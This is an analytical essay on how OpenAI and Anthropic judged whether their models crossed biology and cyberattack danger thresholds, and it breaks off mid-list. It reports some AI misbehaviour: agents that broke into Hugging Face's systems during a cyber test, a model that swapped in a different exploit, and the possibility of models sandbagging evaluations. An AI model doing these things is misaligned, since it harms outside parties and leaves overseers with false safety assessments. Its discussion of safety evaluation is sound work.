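SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early version of this newer OpenAI model, tested with its external classifiers switched off, refused only 2.1% of requests to help evade the screening that companies apply to DNA orders. Earlier models had refused all of them. OpenAI then supplied a new version that refused every request. Versions with the full production safeguards had blocked the requests throughout, but a jailbreak or an exemption for a trusted customer could remove the classifiers' protection.

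### How OpenAI got from results to verdicts

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, published a critique of these reports before the July decision. OpenAI had reported four sets of biology results for o3. The model did well on the first, which OpenAI said was approaching saturation, and matched or clearly beat the expert baseline on the other three. Stein-Perlman thought these results suggested that o3 might already have dangerous capabilities, and certainly didn't rule them out. OpenAI had not explained why it concluded otherwise or what result would have changed its mind.

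The critique also covered Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind, for example, had cleared Gemini 2.5 Pro based on six multiple-choice results, with no comparison with human performance. Stein-Perlman also criticised the companies' elicitation, but accepted that improving it would take substantial resources, whereas explaining how to interpret the results "should be easy".

A commenter under the post gave the best reply, defending very demanding standards for calling a model dangerous. Current tests don't require a model to keep track of a long project or learn as it goes, and the commenter thought this explained much of the gap between test scores and practical usefulness. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues later gave this view some support.

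The reply is a good defence of keeping o3 below High, but it does not answer the complaint about the report. OpenAI could have made this argument in a paragraph and stated what practical result would count. The reply also weakens OpenAI's claim that o3 was "on the cusp", because if high scores on written tests reveal so little about practical help, they could not show how close o3 was to High either. The commenter accepted that Anthropic's failure to explain its reasoning was a problem.

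OpenAI has since answered part of the objection. For GPT-5, it published an indicative threshold of 36.4% for the new troubleshooting test, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. By September 2026, it had published indicative thresholds for all four of its High tests in biology, in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Counting refusals as correct | Indicative threshold |
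|---|---|---|---|
| Virology quiz | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Protocol errors | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Under these lines, the older o3 model's virology score would have been high enough, but its protocol and tacit knowledge scores would not. On the tacit knowledge test, OpenAI uses the experts' consensus score of 80%, but an expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%, and o3 beat that. If OpenAI had used the 80th percentile on every test, o3 would have crossed at least two of the four lines. OpenAI still does not say how many a model must cross.

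### Whether newer models have reached High

OpenAI's wording about GPT-6 Astra was inconsistent. In the summary of its assessment, it said it had determined that the model "reaches" High in biology and chemistry. In the detailed section, it concluded that the model should be "precautionarily treated as High" and added that further laboratory studies might change this.

The detailed wording fits the evidence better. Astra crossed three of the four lines, but OpenAI thinks two of those three tests may be saturated. The tacit knowledge result also depends on how OpenAI treats refusals. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly and refused or avoided a full answer on another 16, which OpenAI counted as correct to get an upper bound. To reach the 80% line, Astra would have needed to get 10 of those 16 right. That is plausible for a model this capable, but OpenAI could have tested it directly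 with a helpful-only version.

Even so, the statement about laboratory studies partly meets Stein-Perlman's demand, because OpenAI named the kind of evidence that could reverse its decision. It did not say how small the uplift in such a study would have to be.

In November 2026, OpenAI used the firmer wording again, determining that GPT-6.2 Astra and its smaller companion, GPT-6.2 Sol, both "meet" the High threshold in biology and chemistry (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). The change from "treat" to "meet" can't be due to higher scores, because results on the High tests had slipped slightly, according to Mowshowitz. SecureBio also found mixed changes and no distinct jump. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the virology quiz, about 3 points above GPT-6 Astra, but did worse on molecular biology and World-Class Biology.

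The new wording is weak evidence that OpenAI has settled the question, because its summary for GPT-6 Astra was just as firm while the detailed section still called the rating precautionary. The safeguards are the same either way, but if a laboratory study found little uplift, OpenAI could drop a precautionary rating more easily than retract a finding.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for tests used to assess High, tests used to assess Critical, and tests that are only informative. This addresses another complaint in Stein-Perlman's post, that readers often could not tell which results a verdict depended on.

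### Why OpenAI says Critical is not reached

A model can reach Critical in biology either by enabling experts to develop a highly dangerous new threat or by completing the whole engineering cycle alone. To assess ChatGPT agent, OpenAI had specialists from the company Signature Science try to design new threats with an unsafeguarded version. They found that it summarised published work well but did not significantly help them design threats that were new, feasible and dangerous.

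By September 2026, OpenAI had begun using prediction tasks based on laboratory data. It reasoned that an expert developing a new threat would face bottlenecks in creative ideas and biological design. It chose the tasks as proxies for design, and none involved making anything dangerous.

| What the model must predict | GPT-6 Astra's best score | GPT-5.6 Sol | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
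| How well variants of a virus used in gene therapy package | 0.528 | 0.529 | 0.600 |
| How mutations change the function of a human protein | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| How well proteins from bat coronaviruses enter the cells of different mammals | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| Which mutations appear as a virus of bacteria evolves (lower is better) | 12.58 | No figure | 9.40 |

Because Astra crossed none of the four lines, OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. It called the lines preliminary and said that setting them was difficult. It had surveyed 14 outside experts for three of them. A moderate change to the lines would not alter the result on the second and third tasks, where Astra fell short by a third or more, but Astra came closer to the line on the first task.

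More seriously, these tasks may not detect the ability that matters. OpenAI was retiring an older test of predicting which proteins would bind to a target, on which Astra scored 0% and its predecessor 7.6%. Yet in November, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported laboratory evidence that proteins designed by GPT-6 models bound to five different targets. Designing a protein is a different task from picking the right one from a list, and neither amounts to designing a pathogen. But the contrast suggests that a low score on one design test is poor evidence of weakness at design in general.

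For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI added a test of creative ideas. Two leading experts in pandemic science tried to draw dangerous ideas out of a version without safeguards. They concluded that the model struggled to combine known concepts into new threats, according to OpenAI's account, quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026). This exercise is direct evidence about one of the bottlenecks and is more realistic than a prediction task.

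This evaluation is limited because only two people took part and OpenAI told them to use minimal, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialist knowledge might. The Critical threshold concerns help for experts, who would bring their own ideas and ask more pointed questions. A model that produces few new ideas unprompted might still help experts test and refine their own ideas.

OpenAI has less evidence about the other route to Critical, in which a model does all the work itself. An outside group, Sequitur Research, had GPT-6.2 Astra run several weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms. The work included recovering from mistakes, and the model received no guidance once a run had begun. OpenAI called the test exploratory and had not yet decided what result would be worrying.

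Mowshowitz doubts that the GPT-6.2 models deserve a Critical rating in biology but is not confident of this, partly because the models might have recognised the tests and deliberately underperformed.

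## How OpenAI went from "cannot rule out" to "reached" on cyberattacks

OpenAI has treated its models as High in biology since July 2025 without clearly settling whether they have reached that threshold. Its first High rating in cybersecurity was equally tentative, but six months later the company resolved a doubt about the more dangerous Critical threshold in under four weeks.

### The February rating

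On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and treated it as High in cybersecurity. The *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* had described the previous version, GPT-5.2-Codex, as "very capable" in cybersecurity but below High. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the new model had reached the High threshold, but could not rule it out.

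OpenAI had studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm and found that each required three skills: finding useful flaws, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. It chose a test for each skill and set a threshold score. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests.

The new model's clearest gain was on simulated networks, where it passed 12 of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex passed 8. The two models tied on a set of hacking puzzles. OpenAI said it had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because its performance was not consistent enough. On CVE-Bench, the test of consistency, the new model scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three attempts out of 102 and could easily be chance.

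OpenAI called success on all three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for High, partly because nobody was defending the simulated networks. The tests could therefore show that a model was below the threshold, but even perfect scores could not show that it had reached it. In an outside evaluation by the security company Irregular, GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a stronger claim than the system card did, describing the model as the first that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026).

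By September, OpenAI had retired CVE-Bench and its hacking puzzles because newer models had saturated them.

### Twenty-five days of doubt about Astra

In early August, a few days of internal tests showed that Astra was much better at programming and hacking than earlier models. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability, and it announced this the next day. On 10 August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) described Astra as having "reached critical hacking abilities", but OpenAI did not give that verdict until 1 September.

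OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that fell short of its new security requirements. Its extended monitoring checked the model's written reasoning and alerted staff who could stop the work. Some training was already on hold because OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber test. Astra was not involved. OpenAI restarted a large training run on 28 August under the new requirements.

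Meanwhile, OpenAI gathered more evidence. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test that gives a model the details of a known flaw in a browser component and asks it to build a working attack. The score is limited evidence of Critical capability because that threshold concerns previously unknown flaws, and Astra may have seen accounts of the known ones in training. OpenAI reported that in one task, Astra could not exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled a different published flaw and used that.

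OpenAI therefore built an internal version from 20 serious flaws that first became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra scored 39.0% on it, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post that treats the gap between the two scores as a sign that the public test is exhausted. The gap may exaggerate the effect of memory, because the two tests may be scored differently. The public test gives full marks for a flaw if any one of five attempts succeeds. Since 39% of 20 is 7.8, the internal score must include partial credit or average several attempts, and an average would be a stricter measure. Astra also found and used two flaws during the internal test that were new to the software's maintainers, which matters more than the score.

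The expert-led tests came closest to the threshold itself. OpenAI gave Astra a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, along with their source code, common research tools and a goal. Its experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but could not suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. Astra succeeded against the operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws to the maintainers and withheld the products' names.

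The threshold requires "many" hardened systems. Two products are too few, but other tests covered more. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra found new flaws in a database system, a browser component and a phone. OpenAI also tested both models on 22 pieces of software similar to those in its own systems, nearly all with previously unknown flaws. Astra broke into 10 and Sol into one.

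Irregular also reported the main evidence against the rating, which was that Astra made no successful attack on a fully hardened target and solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest category. Seven failures are weak evidence of inability, since a model that can solve about 35% of such challenges is consistent with that result under the zero-success formula. Irregular also kept Astra off the internet, while OpenAI gave it web access and up to 64 subagents working in parallel. Because OpenAI did not name its targets, readers cannot tell whether the two companies meant the same thing by "hardened". Overall, there was strong evidence that Astra could defeat some well-protected products, but weaker evidence that it could defeat "many".

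On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra met the threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in a set of jailbreak tests, up from 59% for Sol. OpenAI planned to limit advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

OpenAI gave the higher rating when its safeguards were ready, as it had with GPT-5 in biology. The attacks on the browser and the operating system worked, and their success did not depend on whether OpenAI was prepared. The timing would be a reason for suspicion if the rating had depended mostly on judgment.

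### The UK institute's test

On 1 December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) provided outside support. Zero Energy is a simulated company network that the institute spent five months building, with advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Unlike the institute's earlier networks, it has no deliberately planted way in. The institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards off. The times and costs below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

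| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which puts the 95% lower bound on its success rate in this network at 78%. The institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the institute considered the results especially relevant to the second way of reaching the threshold, carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. OpenAI's September evidence had mostly concerned the first way, finding and exploiting unknown flaws, so the institute's work added to OpenAI's.

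A setup error weakens the result because it gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended. They began much like an intruder who is already inside the network. The institute plans to test the intended and actual starting points separately in its next version. The network also had no security team looking for intruders, and it was smaller than most companies' networks. The institute calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling". That is fair for the ability to move through a network like this one, but the test does not establish a minimum for the ability to break in from outside or avoid detection.

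### Why cyber doubts can be easier to settle

The Critical cyber threshold describes what a model can do to software by itself, so testers can install a copy of a real product, let the model attack it and check whether the attack works. They don't need volunteers or a panel of specialists to guess what score would be worrying. A successful attack proves that the model can attack at least that product. Astra's attacks used previously unknown flaws, so they could not have come from its training data.

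The biological thresholds that caused the most lasting doubt, including CB-1, describe what people could do with a model's help. Researchers can safely test this only with harmless substitutes. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial took eight weeks and was inconclusive, whereas Astra's longest expert-led test took 41 hours.

OpenAI's proxies for Critical capability in biology are even further from the real threat. For example, OpenAI acknowledges that its bat coronavirus task is less relevant to the threat than the design problem it stands for. A score far above the indicative threshold would be worrying, but it would not be enough to be sure that the model could design a pathogen.

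Cyber tests are harmless only if they stay isolated, as the Hugging Face incident showed. Isolated tests can even be useful, because maintainers can fix the flaws the model finds.

The subject alone does not explain the difference, since in February OpenAI could not determine whether GPT-5.3-Codex had reached even the lower, High threshold for cyberattacks. Its tests then used puzzles and simplified networks, so, much as in biology, a high score did not show whether the model could attack real systems. In August, OpenAI tested Astra on real products. It could have tried this with GPT-5.3-Codex, but a weaker model might well have failed, and OpenAI would then have had to decide what the failure meant.

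### Whether a weaker result would have justified "not reached"

A few successes can support "reached" even though the same number of failures cannot support "not reached". Suppose Astra had failed against both the browser and the operating system. If the two were a random sample of hardened products, the 95% upper bound on the share it could defeat would be 78%, far too high to rule out the capability. Two successes give a lower bound of only 22%, but so many hardened systems exist that 22% of them would still be "many". The real products were not a random sample, so these figures illustrate the reasoning but are not exact.

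The outcome also depended on how long OpenAI let the test run. After 24 hours, Astra had no working attack on the browser. After 30 hours it had one, but only against the less protected copy. A company that wanted to announce "not reached" could have stopped at either point, but OpenAI kept going. Time also mattered in the institute's test, where a 40-hour limit would have turned more than half of GPT-6 Astra's successes into failures.

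The number of attempts matters too. In April 2026, the AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos Preview could complete an easier simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has a 34% chance of failing three times in a row, so a tester who made only three attempts could easily have missed the ability. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and also solved a second network that no earlier model had solved, so a "not reached" verdict based on the first version would soon have been out of date.

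OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High but not Critical, and the model later failed every attempt at Zero Energy. But Thesis9 notes that the institute thought more time, more computing or different prompts might have changed the outcome. Sol also solved 17% of the challenges that Irregular rated "Hard", its second-highest category. These results better support the weaker sense of "not reached", that testers did not find the capability, than the claim that Sol lacked it.

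To rule out Critical capability in Astra, OpenAI would have needed to see it fail against dozens of real products, with days of work on each. Even 30 failures in a row would have left an upper bound of 9.5% on its success rate, and OpenAI would still have had to decide whether one hardened system in eleven counts as "many".

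## Judging a model just short of the threshold for novel biological weapons

In June 2026, Anthropic judged whether Claude Mythos 5 had reached CB-2, its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic had no evidence comparable to the working attacks OpenAI had when it decided that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity, because nobody can safely build a new pathogen to see whether a model's design works. Anthropic relied mainly on specialists who questioned the model and on small teams who used it to write plans.

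A model reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts a well-resourced team would otherwise need to get from design to deployment. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was near the threshold but did not cross it, and called that conclusion "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models."

### The June exercises

| Exercise | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|
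| Expert questioning, biology | Anthropic's own panel and one from Deloitte | Two experts rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist or better, and Deloitte's panel found it stronger than Claude Mythos Preview |
| Expert questioning, chemistry | Chemistry experts | Uplift at or near specialist level, occasionally approaching world-leading |
| Chemistry trial | Seven PhD chemists with the model and three with only the internet, each working alone | Mostly moderate uplift |
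| Biology planning trial | Five teams, each with a PhD biologist, an operations expert and an experienced user of language models | Moderate to high uplift at most steps, but critical gaps in every plan |
| Tabletop exercise | Six PhD biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models | Two of three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams |

Anthropic considered the tabletop exercise the strongest single sign of CB-2 capability. As a harmless substitute for weapons work, the teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease, including two of the world's leading experts on that kind of disease, and the other three were general microbiologists. Independent experts graded the plans, and two of the generalist teams scored higher than every specialist team on both scientific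 quality and feasibility.

Anthropic took this to suggest that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage, but six teams are too few to show that. If specialist knowledge made no difference, generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five (3/6 × 2/5). If a specialist team would beat a generalist team two times in three, generalists would still take both places one time in twelve (3/9 × 2/8), under a simple ranking model that gives specialists twice the weight. So the result is only 2.4 times as likely if specialists have no advantage as it is if they have this substantial one.

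All six teams had the model, so the exercise could not show how well the generalists would have done without it. The graders partly made up for this by estimating that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI tools, or 72.5 on average. Since 16 hours is two working days, the average implies that the teams worked about 36 times as fast, or 18 times if the graders meant days of work by one person rather than a pair. Even the lower figure is large, but it rests on estimates by people who did not do the work, and it covers only writing a plan. CB-2 also covers checking that a design works, producing it and deploying it.

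The two trials provided weaker evidence. In the biology trial, the teams reported their own uplift, and Anthropic described no comparison group. The chemistry trial had a comparison group of only three people. Anthropic wrote that the model gave significant uplift relative to that group but published no scores for either group.

Anthropic also used two automated tests from the gene therapy company Dyno Therapeutics. In the first, the model receives measurements of RNA sequences with no explanation of what they represent, predicts the values for other sequences and designs new ones that should score highly. Dyno had given the task to 57 people from the top of the American job market in machine learning for biology. Anthropic set one benchmark at the group's 75th percentile and another at its best result. Mythos 5's average exceeded the first benchmark for both prediction and design, and one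 of its eight attempts produced a better design than any of the 57 people did.

In the second test, models predict which variants of a harmless virus used in gene therapy will assemble correctly. Anthropic set the test's threshold at the score of an existing protein model used in a basic way. Every Claude model since Sonnet 4.6 had beaten that score, so passing it did not distinguish Mythos 5 from them. The results were more informative when Anthropic gave the models training data that could mislead them. Several earlier models did worse with the data than without it, while Mythos 5's performance held steady, which Anthropic took as a sign of better scientific judgment. Anthropic calls both tests necessary but insufficient indicators, so no score on them could have shown that the model had reached CB-2.

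### The weaknesses that decided the verdict

Anthropic named two weaknesses as the most disqualifying, the first of which was in coming up with ideas. The model reliably combined and extended published work, but reviewers rarely considered its approaches new, and it tended to propose complicated designs over simpler ones that were more likely to work. When it went beyond the literature, participants had to use their own expertise to tell promising ideas from speculation.

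The second was poor strategic judgment. The model tended to accept whatever framing a user gave it, and sometimes carried out plans despite having noticed flaws in them. Reviewers repeatedly made it revise or withdraw optimistic plans, and it missed how small errors add up over a long project.

The model's poor judgment is a better reason than its lack of new ideas to conclude that it has not reached the threshold. A team recruits a world-leading specialist partly to be told when its plan will fail, and a model that goes along with a bad plan does not give that warning. The lack of new ideas matters less because a team may have its own ideas and need the specialist to make them work. The generalists' success in the tabletop exercise also shows that a team can produce a highly rated plan with a model that seldom has original ideas.

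Anthropic did not count every fault as disqualifying, because it expected that better software and prompting could fix much of the model's tendency to invent citations and to forget constraints in long sessions. It also noted that it could not test the model's biological designs in a laboratory before launch. This limits the evidence but does not show that the model is weak, since the untested designs might work or fail.

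Two broader considerations also influenced the decision. One was that AI systems tend to do less well in real work than on well-defined tests, which fits the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. The other was that getting the best scientific work out of a model takes scientific expertise, experience with language models and often many attempts. This second argument is stronger for amateurs than for the well-resourced teams that CB-2 concerns, which could hire people with both kinds of experience. Anthropic's chemistry results even suggest that such teams have the most to gain, because the model provided more capability to users with more expertise.

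### Why Anthropic restricted biology anyway

Anthropic released the model for general use as Claude Fable 5, with new classifiers that blocked nearly all biology questions and passed them to a weaker Claude model. It planned to give vetted researchers access to the full biological capabilities of Mythos 5. These restrictions went beyond the ASL-3 classifiers it already used against CB-1 misuse.

The main reason was that the model could still be dangerous even though it fell short of CB-2. Anthropic thought that the model could probably speed up expert teams developing novel weapons and "materially increase their chances of success", and that it might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. Anthropic rated the overall risk of a catastrophe from novel weapons as low but higher than for any earlier model, with significant uncertainty.

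Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) adds the practical reason that the company did not yet have a classifier that could precisely tell harmful research from beneficial research. The two often look alike, since making a live vaccine, for instance, requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and a skilled attacker can disguise a dangerous task as ordinary research. Anthropic chose to block almost everything in biology rather than hold the model back for weeks or months.

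The first classifiers stopped many legitimate users' questions about health and education. In August Anthropic retrained them, which cut the number of biology questions passed to the weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic still blocked questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

These safeguards are weakest against the attackers whom CB-2 describes. Anthropic's new restrictions did more against an outside team using the public product than against a state programme. Classifiers only work on the copies that Anthropic runs, and Anthropic thought a sophisticated, well-resourced state making a determined attempt could have a "significant chance" of getting at the unguarded model, for example by stealing the weights. It did not think such states were prioritising this, or that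 the risk was higher than for other companies' models on the market.

The protections Anthropic applied to Fable 5 look much like the wider protections its policy calls for at CB-2. The two verdicts therefore differed more in who controlled the protections than in the protections themselves, because Anthropic had chosen these restrictions and could decide for itself how far to loosen them.

### From "significantly help" to "functionally substitute"

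Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview in April under an earlier definition of CB-2, which it changed in May, weeks before releasing Mythos 5. According to The Next Web, the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise.

The new wording probably changed the conclusion. In its summary of the June results, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Under the old wording, that comes close to saying the model had reached CB-2. According to The Next Web, the August Risk Report stated both that Anthropic's models may give significant uplift to the relevant threat actors and that they do not meet the new threshold.

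There is some room for doubt, because "significantly" had no fixed meaning in the old definition either. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the April assessment, records that Mythos Preview could already save even experts substantial time. Anthropic had less trouble placing that model below CB-2, so it evidently took significant help to mean more than saving time. But materially increasing a team's chances of success does go beyond saving time, so under the old wording Anthropic could hardly have defended anything firmer than "cannot rule out" for Mythos 5.

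Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the new definition among its policy changes since February. The definition includes its own rationale, which is that scarce expertise is "currently the primary barrier" to novel weapons. If that is right, a model becomes much more dangerous when it removes this barrier, and the threshold should mark that point. The old wording also risked covering any good research assistant, since a tool that helps biologists in general will help malicious ones too. Substitution is also somewhat easier to test, because evaluators can compare generalists who have the model with specialists, as the tabletop exercise did.

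However, a model can add a great deal of risk without substituting for a leading specialist. Suppose ten teams want to develop a weapon and only one can recruit such a specialist. That team has a 20% chance of success, and each of the others has a 2% chance. A model that raises the other nine teams' chances to 10% does not substitute for the specialist, because those teams are still only half as likely to succeed as the team that has one. Yet the expected number of successes nearly triples, from 0.38 to 1.10, because the model helps nine teams. These numbers are invented, but they show why "significant uplift" and "not reached" can both be true under the new definition, and why the combination is not very reassuring.

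Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar objection in August. He considered substitution a reasonable main scenario but worried about looking only at that path. He also argued that companies should face a much higher bar for relaxing their rules, especially when an event that would trigger them is approaching, and should sometimes keep a commitment that now looks mistaken, even if doing so has real drawbacks. The timing of the change leaves Anthropic open to this criticism, but it does not prove that Mythos 5's results prompted the change. Mowshowitz also expected a company whose model was plainly risky but technically below a threshold to act as if the model had crossed it, which Anthropic largely did in biology.

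### The verdicts on Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5

In September, Anthropic determined that Claude Mythos 5.1 did not cross CB-2 either. It worded this judgment with fewer reservations than before, but still described "some uncertainty". It repeated the crop protection exercise with five biologists, two of them specialists. This time the specialist teams scored marginally higher than the generalists, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of submission apart. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure and received the top mark for innovation.

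The order reversed even though Mythos 5.1 was, by Anthropic's assessment, modestly more capable than Mythos 5. The most likely explanation is that different people took part, so the exact ranking in either round is weak evidence. Both rounds support a weaker conclusion, shared by Anthropic and its partner in the exercise, Frontier Design Group, that generalists with the model can largely make up for missing expertise in this task, while specialists keep a modest edge because they notice technical details. For example, some specialists spotted a trade-off between resistance genes that the model had not flagged.

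Expert ratings were Anthropic's most direct evidence that Mythos 5.1 had not reached the CB-2 threshold. The top score on its uplift scale, 4, means the model offers rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert, which is close to what CB-2 requires. Biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2, which means it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Those who had also tested Mythos 5 rated the new model the same or lower. No expert has given any of Anthropic's models a 4. However, the ratings are few and they vary. The chemists' scores, for example, were 3, 3 and 0.

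Anthropic also asked its STEM fellows, who were not weapons specialists, to attempt the same kind of design work as the experts. The model contributed substantially, but the resulting plans were only marginally feasible. The fellows found they needed their own subject knowledge to ask questions that produced useful answers. This trial supports the verdict better than the expert ratings do, because it shows what people without the scarce expertise could achieve.

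Mythos 5.1 had not significantly improved on the two weaknesses from June, and Anthropic reported two more. The model now almost never invented citations, but it sometimes misrepresented a paper's findings, an error that only a reader who knows the field would catch. It was also poorly calibrated on technical matters, presenting guesses as firm estimates and writing laboratory plans that ignored stated limits on space and staff.

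All four share a problem, which is that the reviewers mostly used an earlier helpful-only version of the model. Anthropic suspects that this version's weaknesses were somewhat more pronounced than the finished model's, which matters because the verdict depended on those weaknesses. Anthropic saw similar weaknesses in the finished model too, but said that the difference modestly reduced its confidence.

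Claude Opus 5.5 followed three weeks later. Anthropic found that it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below the threshold. Anthropic reached the same verdict and applied the same wider biology safeguards.

### The outside review of the September verdict

The outside review that criticised Anthropic for relying on possibly fewer than ten experts still agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably fell short of CB-2. It questioned how well the published evidence supported that conclusion and whether the same methods would be adequate for stronger models.

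One objection was that the RNA test might understate the model's ability. The people who took the test had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of computing time and a million tokens, the units of text by which companies price a model's work. The reviewers put the price of the tokens at $50 and a scientist's pay at $150 to $250 an hour, and estimated that people had received 2 to 10 times the resources. At those prices, two to three hours of a scientist's time would cost $300 to $750, or 6 to 15 times as much as the tokens. This is a larger gap than the reviewers estimated, but it excludes the cost of the specialised processor that the model could also use.

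The cost comparison matters less than whether the model would do better with more time. There is some evidence that it would. In a separate version of the test, Anthropic allowed 24 hours and two million tokens, and Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. But the model could also learn from eight graded reports on earlier attempts, so the extra time may not explain the gain. Running the longer test without those reports would show how much the time mattered. A higher score would not have changed the verdict by itself, because Anthropic treats the test as necessary but insufficient.

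The reviewers were more concerned that no outside organisation had checked the verdict. Outsiders had helped with parts of the evidence, including the tabletop exercise and the Dyno tests, but Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of the overall biological risk, though it did disclose one for the model's ability to do AI research. When a verdict depends on interpreting experts' impressions, someone who can read the unpublished feedback can check much more than someone who sees only a summary. The reviewers also wanted new automated tests, since Anthropic had apparently introduced none for CB-2 since May. They warned that slow exercises with specialists might become impractical as models improve faster.

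### Mowshowitz's doubts about Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and again judged it to be below CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from two new exercises, one on viruses that infect bacteria and one on rare-earth metals.

| Measure | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|
| Graders' estimate of the time needed to reproduce the work without the model | 15 working days (8.4 for Opus 5.5) |
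| Participants who said they could not have finished in 16 hours without it | 13 of 16 (bacterial viruses), 14 of 16 (rare earths) |
| Highest feasibility score for any report so far | 3 out of 10 |
| Highest-rated report | By a team with expertise in bacterial viruses |

The feasibility score is the most reassuring of these results. The model helped teams produce work that would otherwise have taken weeks, but none of it was rated as practical. The score also helps in interpreting the June exercise, which ranked teams and so showed only which plan was better, not whether any would have worked. Anthropic found that the model still exaggerated how new its ideas were and cited literature only superficially related to the problem.

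Mowshowitz agreed with the verdict but called such decisions "a function of vibes". Anthropic collects many results, sees that most have risen moderately, and then decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. He wanted to know what kind of higher number would have led Anthropic to decide that it had. This criticism is fair, because Anthropic has not said that any particular result would be enough. A score of 4 from several experts on its rating scale is an obvious candidate.

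Mowshowitz worries more that the method will miss a sudden change. He expects somebody to find a way around the weaknesses that now hold the models back, and is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance". An existing model could become more dangerous in this way months after Anthropic assessed it, for example if a user built software that checked every plan for compounding errors. In September, Anthropic acknowledged that better software and prompting partly corrected the weaknesses, but said that gaps in ideas and knowledge remained even after persistent effort.

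Comparing each model with its predecessor can also hide cumulative progress, which was OpenAI's reason for treating ChatGPT agent as High. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 near the threshold in June and then reported modest gains for Mythos 5.1. Mowshowitz read the Mythos 5.2 results as a further modest improvement. Anthropic can answer that the gains have been mostly in speed and breadth, while the disqualifying weaknesses have barely changed. That answer holds as long as those weaknesses are what keep the models below CB-2.

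Anthropic kept the restrictions. Fable 5.2 has strong biology safeguards, and organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### Do such thresholds favour "not crossed"?

Shortly after the release of Mythos 5, one commentator argued that thresholds like CB-2 push companies towards a verdict of "not crossed", even when everyone acts in good faith. The argument has five steps:

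1. CB-2 describes a complete process, from designing a weapon to deploying it.
2. No company can ethically test the complete process, so companies test substitutes such as knowledge, planning and single tasks.
3. A verdict of "reached" needs evidence about the whole process, while a verdict of "not reached" needs only one step that is missing or uncertain.
4. A company can therefore always describe its results as suggestive but insufficient.
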